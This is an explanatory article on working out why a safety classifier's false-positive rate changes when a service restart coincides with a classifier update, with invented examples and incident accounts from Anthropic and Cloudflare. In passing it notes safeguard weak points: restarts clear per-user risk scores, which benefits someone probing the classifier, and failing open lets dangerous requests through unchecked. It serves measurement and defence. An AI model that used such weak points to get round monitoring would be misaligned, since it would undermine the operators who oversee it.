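# Finding what changed a safety system's false-positive rate when a restart coincided with an update

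## Why a fall in false positives after an update may not be due to the update

A safety classifier is a program that reads the requests people send to an AI model, and often the model's answers, and flags the ones that look dangerous. Companies use classifiers to keep their models from helping with, for instance, chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers also flag harmless requests by mistake, so engineers keep releasing new versions that they hope will do so less often. Engineers commonly restart the service to install a new version, and the restart can also change the number of mistakes. Comparing the mistakes before and after an update therefore may not show the effect of the new version alone.

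In an invented example, a service screens 200,000 harmless requests a day. One night its engineers install a newly trained classifier and restart the service. The service wrongly flagged 2,000 harmless requests on the old classifier's last day and 1,200 on the new classifier's first day. The new classifier may have caused the drop of 800, but nobody can tell from these two counts.

### How a classifier comes to flag a harmless request

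A classifier gives each request a score, with higher scores for requests that more closely resemble the dangerous material in its training data. Engineers choose a threshold, and the service flags every request whose score reaches it. A flag may lead to a refusal, a second check, or an answer from a less capable model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The first classifier, which needs little compute, scores every exchange using the model's internal activity. About 5.5% of traffic passes its threshold and goes on to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the model refuses. In several experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection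 of chatbot conversations.

A false positive is a harmless request that the safety system flags or blocks. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless requests, so the invented service's rate fell from 1.00% to 0.60%. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the system flags. Raising the threshold tends to lower both rates. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stricter threshold on an email filter built on Claude Sonnet 4 cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. A lower false-positive rate is an improvement only if the detection rate has not dropped, which can't be determined from counts of harmless requests.

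Many services also take account of what happened earlier. They may keep caches of past decisions, counters, a risk score for each user, a learned baseline of normal traffic, or the history of a session. All that a running system remembers between requests is its state. A system is cold when its state has just been cleared and warm once the state has refilled to its usual level. The release is the change under study, here the newly trained classifier. The restart is the stopping and starting of the service, with everything that this clears or reloads. In the invented service both happened in the same night:

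| | Day before | Day after |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | old | new |
| State | warm | cold |
| Harmless requests | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| False positives | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| False-positive rate | 1.00% | 0.60% |

### The causal question

The two columns differ in both the classifier and the state, but the engineers want to know the effect of the classifier alone. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. For the invented service, this is the difference between the observed false-positive rate and the rate the old classifier would have had on the same day, after the same restart. Nobody can observe the second rate, because the service ran the new classifier that day. All methods for finding the cause therefore need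 a good substitute for it.

Suppose nothing else changed overnight. The missing number, the rate the old classifier would have shown after a restart, then splits the fall into two parts. The change from 1.00% to the missing number is the restart effect, and the change from there to 0.60% is the release effect, caused by the new classifier. The engineers' records would look the same in each of three cases. If the old classifier would still have shown 1.00% after a restart, the release caused the whole fall of 0.40 percentage points. If it would have shown 0.60%, the release had no effect on the false-positive rate. If it would have shown 0.50%, the new classifier raised the rate by 0.10 points, but the restart lowered it by more, so the overall rate still fell.

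A confounder is something that coincides with the release and also changes the false-positive rate. The restart coincides with the release because the engineers do both in one operation. It can also change the rate. For example, a service may flag users more readily if it has flagged them recently, and it stops doing so when a restart clears its record of those flags. Shadish and colleagues take three conditions for causation from the philosopher John Stuart Mill: the cause came first, it is related to the effect, and no other plausible explanation remains. The new classifier meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the restart could also explain the fall.

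### Why more data does not help

A statistician's first suspicion about a change between two days is usually chance, since even a service that never changes will flag slightly different numbers of harmless requests from day to day. The standard error measures how large such accidental differences tend to be. With 200,000 requests on each day it is

√(0.0100 × 0.9900 / 200,000 + 0.0060 × 0.9940 / 200,000) ≈ 0.00028,

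or about 0.03 percentage points. The observed fall of 0.40 points is some fourteen times as large, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.46 points. The formula treats every request as independent, which is too kind, because one person may send hundreds of similar requests that the classifier gets wrong together. But even if this clumping quadrupled the variance, the fall would still be about seven standard errors. The rate really did go down.

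The same calculation does not help identify the cause. Ten times the traffic on the same two days would shrink the standard error to about 0.009 points, but the engineers would then have a very precise estimate of the release effect and the restart effect added together. If the service restarts at every release, averaging over twenty releases would still combine the two effects. Shadish and colleagues note that a study with impeccable statistics can still reach the wrong causal conclusion, and this is a clear example. To separate the effects, the engineers need data in which the restart and the release do not always happen together.

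### The classical threats to a before-and-after comparison

A before-and-after comparison estimates a change's effect by measuring the same system before and after it. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), written for researchers on teaching, introduces this design as a "bad example" and uses it to illustrate rival explanations for an observed change. Four of these apply readily to software.

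**Coincident events.** Something besides the treatment may happen between the two measurements, a threat that Campbell and Stanley call history. They cite a 1940 classroom study in which students changed their attitudes after reading Nazi propaganda, but France fell while they were reading. In the invented service, an exam period might end on the night of the release, so that fewer students ask hard chemistry questions the next day. Harder questions can produce more false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier Anthropic system, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on the chemistry questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those of GPQA, a much harder one. At those rates, if 1.6 in every hundred harmless requests changed from the hard kind to the easy kind, the overall rate would drop by about 0.4 percentage points without any change to the classifier.

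The restart also belongs under this heading, but it is harder to rule out than the fall of France during a classroom study. That event coincided with the study by chance, so repeating the study elsewhere would expose the coincidence. A restart accompanies each release by design, so repeating the update would not separate their effects.

**Drift over time.** People and their requests change gradually even without an update, which Campbell and Stanley call maturation. Users of the invented service might slowly learn which phrasings trigger a flag and avoid them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that operators set up safety classifiers on the assumption that future requests will resemble the ones used for calibration. When that stops being true, operators get no immediate warning because reliable labels of what was harmless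 arrive late, and a periodic check may take days or weeks to find the problem. Drift matters little when an operator compares neighbouring days, but a good deal when comparing quarters. *Canarying Releases*, by engineers at Google, warns against before-and-after evaluation for the related reason that time is among the largest sources of change in a service's measurements.

**Regression to the mean.** Operators often update a classifier when complaints peak, and after a peak the rate is likely to fall anyway. Any single day's rate is partly the usual level and partly luck. A day that stands out as bad has probably had bad luck, and the luck on a later day is likely to be more ordinary. Campbell and Stanley show the size of the effect with artificial test scores. The average is 10, the correlation between a first and a second test is 0.50, and pupils who scored 7 the first time average 8.5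 the second time, halfway back to the mean, though nobody has learned anything. In general the expected second value is

mean + correlation × (first value − mean).

Another invented service has a daily rate that varies around 1.00%, with the same correlation of 0.50 between the two days compared. Its engineers rush out an update on a day when the rate has reached 1.30%. The formula gives 1.15% for the later day, a fall of 0.15 points even if the update does nothing. Shadish and colleagues describe the same pattern in people who join a weight-control clinic just after their weight has surged. The warning sign is that somebody chose the moment, or the cases, because of an extreme value. An operator makes the same mistake by picking out the customers with the most false positives and then reporting how much better they fared after the release. A release on a date fixed months ahead largely avoids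 this problem, and so does the first invented service, since 1.00% is its usual level.

**Changed measurement.** The yardstick may move while the thing measured stays put, which Campbell and Stanley call instrumentation. In the invented service, someone has to decide which flagged requests were harmless, and if the reviewers received new guidelines in the week of the release, the count of false positives would shift with the guidelines. Published figures raise a related difficulty over what the "before" figure measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in December 2025, against 0.38% reported for the earlier one. Their own re-implementation of the earlier design, however, comes out at 0.073%. The improvement is 0.33 points against one baseline and 0.023 points against the other. (These are also shares of all traffic, harmful requests included,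 and so are not false-positive rates in the strict sense.)

Several threats can act at once, and their effects may add up or partly cancel. Shadish and colleagues suggest taking them one at a time and asking whether each would have moved the result in the observed direction. For the invented service, little drift could occur between two neighbouring days, and the starting rate was not a peak. The engineers can check the calendar and the reviewers' guidelines in an afternoon, but none of these checks rules out the restart as a cause.

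### Who needs the answer, and what a wrong one costs

The engineers who run the classifier need to know what caused the fall because they must decide whether to keep the release. Campbell and Stanley describe a school principal choosing between an old textbook and a revised one, who can err by adopting the new book when it is no better or by keeping the old one when the new one is better. Similarly, engineers who credit the release with an improvement caused by the restart will keep a classifier that may cost more to run, or catch fewer harmful requests, without reducing false positives. They can just as easily reject a good release. Some services store a record of trusted users, and a restart that erases it will raise the false-positive rate for a while. If a good release goes live at the same time, the engineers may blame it for the rise and roll it back.

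Small errors in the rate also affect how much work people have to do. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day. Its analysts review about 500 legitimate emails daily at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 750 at 1.5%. If the rate fell because of the restart and a manager staffs the review desk for the lower figure, the desk will be short of people once the state has refilled. Customers and auditors who read about a published improvement have the same interest in its cause, but usually have much less information.

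The most serious mistake is to loosen a safeguard. An operator who sees false positives drop by 40% may conclude that the new classifier can now tell harmless from harmful on its own, and switch off a second layer such as the tracking of risky accounts or a human check. If the drop came from the cold state, false positives will rise again as the state refills, but the second layer will be gone. Operators are under pressure to make this mistake. Campbell and Stanley observe that a school principal without evidence on how well pupils learn will give too much weight to money and complaints. With a safety classifier, the complaints come from people whose harmless requests it blocked, while people who obtained dangerous answers have no reason to complain.

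## What a restart changes besides the software under study

When a program stops, it loses whatever it held only in working memory, and when it starts again, it rereads its files and settings. How much a restart clears depends on where the service keeps its records. Restarting a classifier erases a counter held in its own memory but not a risk score stored in a separate database. The false-positive rates of two services that run the same classifier can therefore move in opposite directions after the same kind of restart.

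### Cleared memory

Some safety systems are stricter with users whose requests were recently flagged. OpenAI says that many recent risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can trigger additional checks on every request from the account, including those about other subjects. The checks are temporary, but OpenAI gives no fixed duration because new risky-looking activity extends them. Each extra check delays a harmless request and could block it by mistake. Anthropic similarly lists "account trust signals" among the ways it tries to block fewer legitimate requests to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Neither company explains where it keeps these records or whether a restart would clear them.

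The invented service from the previous section keeps a risk score for each user in working memory, so a restart erases the scores. The service recalculates the scores every night from the past three days' flags, and it applies a stricter threshold to users with high scores. All the numbers below are invented.

| Who sends the harmless requests | Requests a day | False positives, warm | False positives, cold |
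|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a high score before the restart | 8,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| All other users | 192,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,000 (1.00%) | 1,400 (0.70%) |

After a restart the ordinary threshold applies to everyone, and 600 mistaken flags disappear. The old classifier would therefore have shown 0.70% on the day after the update, which is the number the engineers were missing. Of that day's fall from 1.00% to 0.60%, the restart caused 0.30 percentage points and the new classifier 0.10. If the engineers had restarted the old version without any release, its rate would have risen by 0.10 percentage points a day as new flags accumulated, from 0.70% on the first day back to 1.00% on the fourth. The restart probably lowers the detection rate too, which counts of harmless requests don't measure, because someone who has spent the week probing the classifier with dangerous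 requests also gets the ordinary threshold back.

Resetting counters of requests or flags per hour has the same effect, but only for one counting period. Losing an allowlist, a record of trusted users or texts, raises the false-positive rate instead. An automatic allowlist refills by itself, but if people approved the entries, the rate stays higher until someone notices the loss and restores them.

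A restart that clears a cache of past verdicts can raise or lower the false-positive rate. If the classifier would give the same verdicts again, clearing the cache only slows the service, apart from small run-to-run variation from hardware and batching. Clearing affects the rate when the cached verdicts came from another source. If the cache held human reviewers' corrections of mistaken blocks, those mistakes return. If it held mistaken blocks by an older classifier, they may disappear for good.

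Cleared memory shows up in the logs if the service logs its own state. The number of users with a high score drops to zero, or cache hits nearly vanish and then recover. It also helps to log each request's score alongside the threshold the service applied. In the invented service, a restart without a release would change the thresholds but not the scores of harmless requests. Fallback, the practice of sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, can also leave a trace. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers about the earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, automated monitors send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, and the request logs show which model answered. If the fallback model suddenly answered fewer requests after a restart, while similar requests kept coming in, that would suggest the restart cleared something.

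OpenAI also wrote there that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. A system that judges each request separately has less state to lose in a restart, so its false-positive rate should change less.

### Detectors that must relearn what is normal

Some detectors look for unusual behaviour instead of dangerous content, so they first have to learn what is usual. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes several in Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that watches an organisation's accounts for signs of intrusion. One raises an alert when activity comes from a country that nobody in the organisation has visited recently. Another looks for a user who appears in two places in less time than it would take to travel between them. Each has a seven-day learning period during which it raises no alerts for new locations.

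Microsoft gives these periods for new deployments and new users, not for a restart that wipes the learned profile, and a well-built detector would save its profile to disk. But a detector that did lose its profile would repeat its first week, raising no alerts of this kind, false or true. An operator comparing the weeks before and after such a restart would see a large but temporary drop in false positives.

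A detector can also raise more alerts before it has finished learning. Customers can choose this behaviour in Microsoft Defender for Identity, a related product that monitors logins and user directories. By default, some of its detections wait for a learning period and filter out activity that is common in the organisation. At lower threshold settings, they may raise alerts immediately, stop filtering or ignore what they have learned. The product's test mode sets all thresholds to low, and Microsoft notes that some of the resulting alerts are about legitimate activity. Whether incomplete learning raises or lowers the number of alerts therefore depends on what the detector does during the learning period.

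The effect of relearning usually fades by the end of the learning period, though some of it can last. A detector that relearns during a holiday week treats holiday traffic as normal and may flag ordinary office work for some time afterwards. Engineers can recognise relearning from each profile's start date and from alert counts by type, which show one type stopping or suddenly multiplying while the others stay steady.

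### Lost session history

A restart that wipes the earlier messages in a conversation can make a harmless request look alarming. A gardener who has been asking about aphids may write, "How much do I need to kill all of them?" With only that sentence to judge, the classifier may well flag it. Losing the history can also prevent a false positive. If a novelist asks about poisons for a plot and then about train timetables, a system that weighs the whole conversation might flag the timetable question as well. Losing the history also helps an attacker who spreads a dangerous question over several innocent-looking messages.

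Only sessions that were open when the system restarted lose their history, so the effect normally fades within hours as people finish old conversations and begin new ones. The logs will contain sessions that began before the restart but where the classifier received only the latest message. If flags are unusually common or rare in those sessions, and normal in sessions that began afterwards, lost history is a likely cause.

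### Anthropic's cache-clearing fault

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026, gives an unusually detailed public account of what happens when a system repeatedly loses its history. It describes a fault in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. The fault began with a software change, not a restart, and it lowered the quality of answers. It had nothing to do with false positives.

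Claude Code keeps the model Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. To make follow-up requests cheaper, Anthropic also caches recent conversation text until a session has been inactive for a while. Its engineers reasoned that a session idle for more than an hour had already lost its cached text, so dropping old reasoning at that point would add little expense. The change they shipped on 26 March was supposed to drop it once and then return to sending the full history. Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later turn discarded all but the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

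The fault cleared the session's reasoning at every turn, so affected sessions stayed cold until they ended. The effect of a single clearing would have faded, because a session builds up new reasoning as it continues. The fault also depended on a session's history, so a tester who opened a new session and typed the same messages would have seen nothing wrong. Tests of safety systems with per-user state have the same weakness, because new test accounts have no history of flags.

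Two other changes made the cause harder to find. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the interface seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said the tool felt less intelligent, so the lower effort and the cache-clearing fault were both active for twelve days. On 16 April, six days after the cache fix, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

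The cache-clearing fault had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's thinking, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a news report for software developers, adds that staff and customers were using different builds of the tool. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

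The word limits passed testing for a different reason. They were tested for several weeks, but on too narrow a set of evaluations. Engineers later used a broader set to measure the effect of removing individual lines of the instructions, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had measured a slight loss of intelligence from the lower reasoning effort beforehand, but judged it acceptable.

The fault showed up in cache misses, though not in the measurements of quality. Each turn dropped reasoning from the conversation, so requests kept missing the cache, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. A single restart causes a burst of cache misses that fades. If the misses stay high, something may be clearing the state repeatedly.

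### Changes that wait for the next start

Many programs read their settings, thresholds and word lists only when they start, so an edit to any of these has no effect until the next restart, which may be weeks later. In another invented case, someone deletes several common chemical names from a service's list of blocked terms on 2 March. The running service keeps using the old list until 20 March, when the engineers restart it to install a new classifier. Chemistry students see fewer mistaken refusals from that day on, and the engineers credit the new classifier instead of the shorter list.

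A restart can also load software libraries that were updated earlier but not yet in use. It can also bring in a new version of the AI model that the classifier guards, and a threshold chosen for the old model may then fail on the new one.

These changes can raise or lower the false-positive rate, and their effect lasts until someone edits the file again. Rolling back the classifier does not undo them, because the rollback usually involves another restart, which reads the same edited file. So if a rollback does not restore the old rate, the engineers have reason to check what else the service loaded.

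A service can easily keep this evidence by logging, at each start, the version of every component and a checksum of every file (a short code that changes when the file's contents change). Any file that differs from the previous start is a possible cause. In the invented case, the list's modification date of 2 March would also show that the list was edited before the release.

### Default scores and time-outs

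A service is more likely to be unable to check a request just after a restart, while some servers are still loading the classifier or connecting to their databases. It then either blocks the request (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open).

Products differ in whether they refuse or allow a request when the check on it is unavailable or too slow. LangWatch, which makes software for checking AI applications, waits up to five seconds for a check and by default refuses the request if the check has not finished. Envoy's *External Authorization* describes the same default for Envoy, a program that directs network traffic, which denies requests if the outside service that approves them is unavailable. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the opposite behavior for the AI models on its Azure cloud, where a request completes without filtering if the content filter is down or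 too slow.

Failing closed raises the false-positive rate far more than failing open lowers it. Suppose that the invented service fails to check 5% of its harmless requests in the first hour after a restart, which is about 417 requests at 200,000 a day. If the service fails closed, it blocks them all, which adds about 0.21 percentage points to the rate for the whole day. If it fails open, it avoids only the three or so false positives that it would have produced among them at its cold rate of 0.70%, which lowers the daily rate by about 0.0015 points. Failing open also lets 5% of dangerous requests through unchecked in that hour.

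The effect ends when the checks work again, usually within minutes or hours, and it leaves error messages. Azure adds a "content_filter_error" to the response. LangWatch returns code 503 when it cannot reach the check or the check times out. If the check fails, LangWatch returns 403 with the label "guardrail_blocked" and a message about the failure. An analyst who counted only the labels could mistake such failures for the classifier's decisions.

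Sometimes the classifier runs, but one of its inputs is missing and the service fills in a default value. If that default looks dangerous, the service can block many harmless requests without reporting an error.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, described such a case in detail. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to be automated, and customers write rules that block requests whose scores indicate a bot. The model reads its list of features, the traits it uses to judge a request, from a file. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

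At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The change let users see information about an underlying set of tables that had been hidden from them before. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name alone, without specifying the database, so it now found duplicates. The file doubled in size. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles incoming traffic, reserved memory for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the faulty file contained more than 200. (Doubling 60 would give only 120. Cloudflare writes at one point that the rows "more than" doubled, but does not explain the rest of the increase.)

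The effect depended on the proxy version, because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time. The new proxy crashed and returned error pages. The old one ran without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots saw large numbers of false positives, while those whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. Anyone who compared only false positives between the two proxies that day would have favoured the new one, even though it was returning error pages instead of serving users.

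Cloudflare's email filter erred in the opposite direction when it temporarily lost a source of reputation data for internet addresses. It became less accurate at detecting spam, and some of its detections did not trigger.

The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. Every five minutes, the network might receive either a good file or a bad one. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's public status page then failed too. Because that page is hosted entirely outside Cloudflare's network, some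 of the team thought both were under attack, but the second failure was a coincidence.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and tested an old one. They then distributed the old file and forced the core proxy to restart, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally. The rest of the recovery took until 17:06, while engineers restarted other services that were in a bad state.

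The core proxy got the restored file and the forced restart together, so its recovery alone could not show which of them mattered. The test at 14:24 had already shown a successful recovery with the old file. Earlier, the network had also recovered several times when a good file arrived, before the engineers forced any restart, although some crashed proxies may have restarted on their own. These repeated failures and recoveries, which had suggested an attack, were good evidence about the file because good and bad versions had alternated on the same network. The restart also seems to have mattered, since ThousandEyes lists restarting the crashed proxies as a necessary part of the fix.

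The outage also shows that a system's behaviour can change without a release or a restart. Nobody had installed a new version of the bot model that morning, and a routine that ran every five minutes sent the file to running machines. An operator who logs only software releases would have no record of such a change. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that introduces changes to settings and data files gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically.

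### Retries, backlogs and different users

Requests that arrive after an interruption differ somewhat from those that arrived before it. When Cloudflare restored the feature file, people who had been unable to log in to its dashboard all tried again. The backlog and repeated attempts overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, until Cloudflare added capacity.

After a restart, people and programs repeat requests that failed during the downtime. These are mostly ordinary requests, so they increase traffic without changing the false-positive rate much. Repeats of flagged requests have a larger effect. If the people behind the invented service's 1,400 false positives on a cold day each tried once more and got the same result, the service would count 2,800 false positives in 201,400 harmless requests. The rate would rise from 0.70% to 1.39%, even though no more people had been wrongly flagged.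 These retries usually subside within hours. In the logs, they appear as identical or nearly identical requests from the same account within a few minutes.

Some users may stay away for longer. ThousandEyes saw organisations begin to route their traffic around Cloudflare at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X left at about 13:40 and returned the next day, and some organisations stayed away for 24 hours or more. During that time Cloudflare's filters handled traffic from a different set of customers. If the customers who leave a safety system have many false positives, the rate falls while they are away; if they have few, it rises. Engineers can detect the shift by counting requests per customer, then adjust for the mix of users when they calculate the rate.

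### Transient and lasting effects

Transient effects fade as the state refills. In the simplest case, the false-positive rate on a given day is

warm rate − (warm rate − cold rate) × share of the state still missing.

For the old version of the invented service, the missing share is 1 on the first day and 2/3, 1/3 and 0 on the next three days, so the rate climbs from 0.70% to 1.00%. It averages 0.91% over the first week and 0.98% over the first thirty days. Measuring for longer therefore reduces a transient effect on the average but does not remove it.

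Frequent restarts can make a transient effect permanent. If the invented service restarted every third night, it would cycle through daily rates of 0.70%, 0.80% and 0.90%, averaging 0.80%. If it restarted every night, the rate would stay at 0.70%. A service's usual rate may therefore differ from its warm rate. A team that switched from monthly to nightly restarts would see a lasting fall in false positives without improving the classifier, and would probably catch fewer repeat offenders.

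Other effects last because nothing in the system reverses them. Edited start-up files stay in force, hand-made allowlists stay empty and some customers never return. Resetting per-user risk scores can also have a lasting effect if mistaken flags were keeping those scores high. A harmless user with a high score faces a stricter threshold, which produces more mistaken flags and keeps the score high. A restart clears the score, and under the ordinary threshold the user may never collect enough flags to regain it. The invented service does not behave like this, since its old version returns to 1.00%.

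Waiting is a simple way to remove a restart's transient effects from a comparison. The wait must last until the slowest part of the state has rebuilt, so a service with hourly counters, three-day risk scores and a detector that learns for seven days needs at least a week. But waiting cannot separate a restart's lasting effects from those of the release. If the false-positive rate is still lower after a week, the cause may be the new classifier or a word list that someone edited a month ago but the service only loaded when it restarted.

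### What to record at every restart

Much of the evidence is lost unless someone saves it at the time. For example, once the memory is gone, nobody can count how many users had a high risk score. Engineers therefore need records from just before the service stops and just after it starts, plus regular counts until the slowest part of the state has refilled. They should keep the same records for crashes and routine restarts, because a restart without a release shows the effect of restarting alone.

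| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| When each server stopped, started and took its first request, and the reason for the restart | Which requests met a cold system; restarts that happened without a release |
| Version of the classifier, its threshold, the software libraries and the AI model it guards | Whether the release was the only new component |
| Checksum and modification date of every settings file, word list and data file, including those that refresh while the service runs | Earlier edits that took effect at start-up; faulty files like Cloudflare's |
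| Number of cache entries, allowlist entries, active counters and users with high risk scores, before and after | What the restart cleared and how quickly it refills |
| Date on which each learned profile begins, and the length of its learning period | Detectors that are relearning |
| Number of open sessions, and how much history the classifier received for each | Requests judged without their context |
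| For each request: its score, the threshold applied and any input replaced by a default | Whether a flag came from the content, the user's history or a missing input |
| Time-outs and failed checks, with separate counts for requests blocked and let through | Blocks that no classifier decided on; gaps in protection |
| Repeated requests, and total requests per customer | Retries, backlogs and a changed mix of users |
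| Other releases, experiments and changes of settings active at the time | Overlapping causes, as in Claude Code |
| False positives per hour on the first day, then per day | Whether the change fades or lasts |

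## Measuring the false-positive rate in the same way before and after

Engineers can log every flag, but someone has to judge which flagged requests were harmless, and reasonable people disagree about borderline ones, such as a security tester's request for code that exploits a known flaw. The hypothetical service's counts of 2,000 and 1,200 are comparable only if the engineers made both counts the same way.

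### Why the rate is hard to observe

Operators usually review only flagged requests, since nothing draws attention to a request that passed. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias" because doctors mostly verify positive test results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan has a false-positive rate of 42% and a detection rate of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 100 abnormal and 400 normal scans changes these rates to 9% and 57%.

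Researchers often make this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

Labels also arrive late, as Leong points out, so the false-positive rate can seem to improve if an analyst measures it too soon. Suppose that users eventually win 100 appeals for each day of traffic, half of them within three days and the rest within two weeks. An analyst who checks three days after a release will find 50 successful appeals for the first day after the release and 100 for a day a month earlier. The rate will seem to have halved because users have not yet won the other 50 appeals.

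### The share of flags that are wrong

A reviewer who reads only flagged requests can work out the share of flags that are wrong, which is the number of false positives divided by all flags. People easily confuse this with the false-positive rate, which divides the same number by all harmless requests. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
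| Harmless requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmful requests | 1,250 | 250 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 1,000 | 200 |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |

The classifier improved slightly for harmless users and still catches four in five harmful requests. But most of the attackers left, perhaps because the service was down for an hour, so mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining flags. That share matters to the people who staff a review desk, but it is a poor guide to whether a release helped harmless users, because it depends on how many attackers are using the service.

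### Substitutes for the rate

Because careful review is slow and expensive, operators often track something easier to count. A restart can change each of the usual substitutes without changing the false-positive rate:

| Substitute | Main weakness | How a restart can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate or fallback rate | Includes harmful requests that the system flagged correctly | Attackers leave during the downtime; the fallback model fails to start, so the service refuses flagged requests instead of passing them on |
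| Successful appeals | Leaves out users who never appeal | The appeal form is offline, or a backlog delays decisions |
| Complaints | Depends on users' mood as well as on mistakes | People annoyed by the outage also complain about refusals they would otherwise have ignored |
| An AI grader's verdicts | Includes the grader's own mistakes | The restart loads a new grader or new instructions, which label the same requests differently |

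The flag rate is the most useful of these because engineers can count flags immediately and exactly. Also, if a system flags 0.05% of all requests and nearly all are harmless, its false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. However, a fall in the flag rate could mean fewer mistakes, fewer attackers or more missed attacks. The same caution applies to Anthropic's published fallback figures for its model Claude Fable 5.

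An AI grader is a language model that labels requests or answers according to written instructions. It can label far more requests than people can, but its labels depend on its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier reports directly with the new ones. It adds that error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic. An operator therefore cannot take the "before" figure from an old report and the "after" figure from a new one.

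### Labelling both periods together

The engineers should relabel requests from both periods in one batch. They first write down what counts as harmless, including how to label common borderline cases, before anyone sees the results. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) notes that in practice people define "unsafe" as whatever the deployed classifier flags. That definition would make a comparison circular, because every flag would count as correct. The paper instead judges classifiers against the operator's written policy. If the policy changed with the release, the reviewers should apply one version of it to both periods.

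Next, the engineers draw four random samples: flagged and unflagged requests from before the release, and the same from after it. The same kind of reviewer should label all four. If human experts check the flagged requests and a less accurate AI grader checks the rest, the measured error rates can be biased. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the equivalent in medicine, where using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is at identifying both positives and negatives.

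The engineers then shuffle the samples and remove dates, version numbers and the classifier's verdict. Reviewers should see the request and the earlier conversation, but not the service's answer, because a refusal would reveal the verdict. Some clues will remain, such as a user's mention of the outage.

Medical trials offer the best evidence that hiding this information matters. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies covering 83 trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others did not. Those who knew made the treatment look better, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), where 1 means no difference. The bias seems to be larger when the outcome is a matter of opinion. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 0.64 for subjective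 yes-or-no outcomes, though from a single study and with a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96). The effect was negligible when its analysis combined objective and subjective outcomes. Whether a request is harmless is usually a matter of opinion, and reviewers who hope that the new classifier is better may judge unclear cases in its favour.

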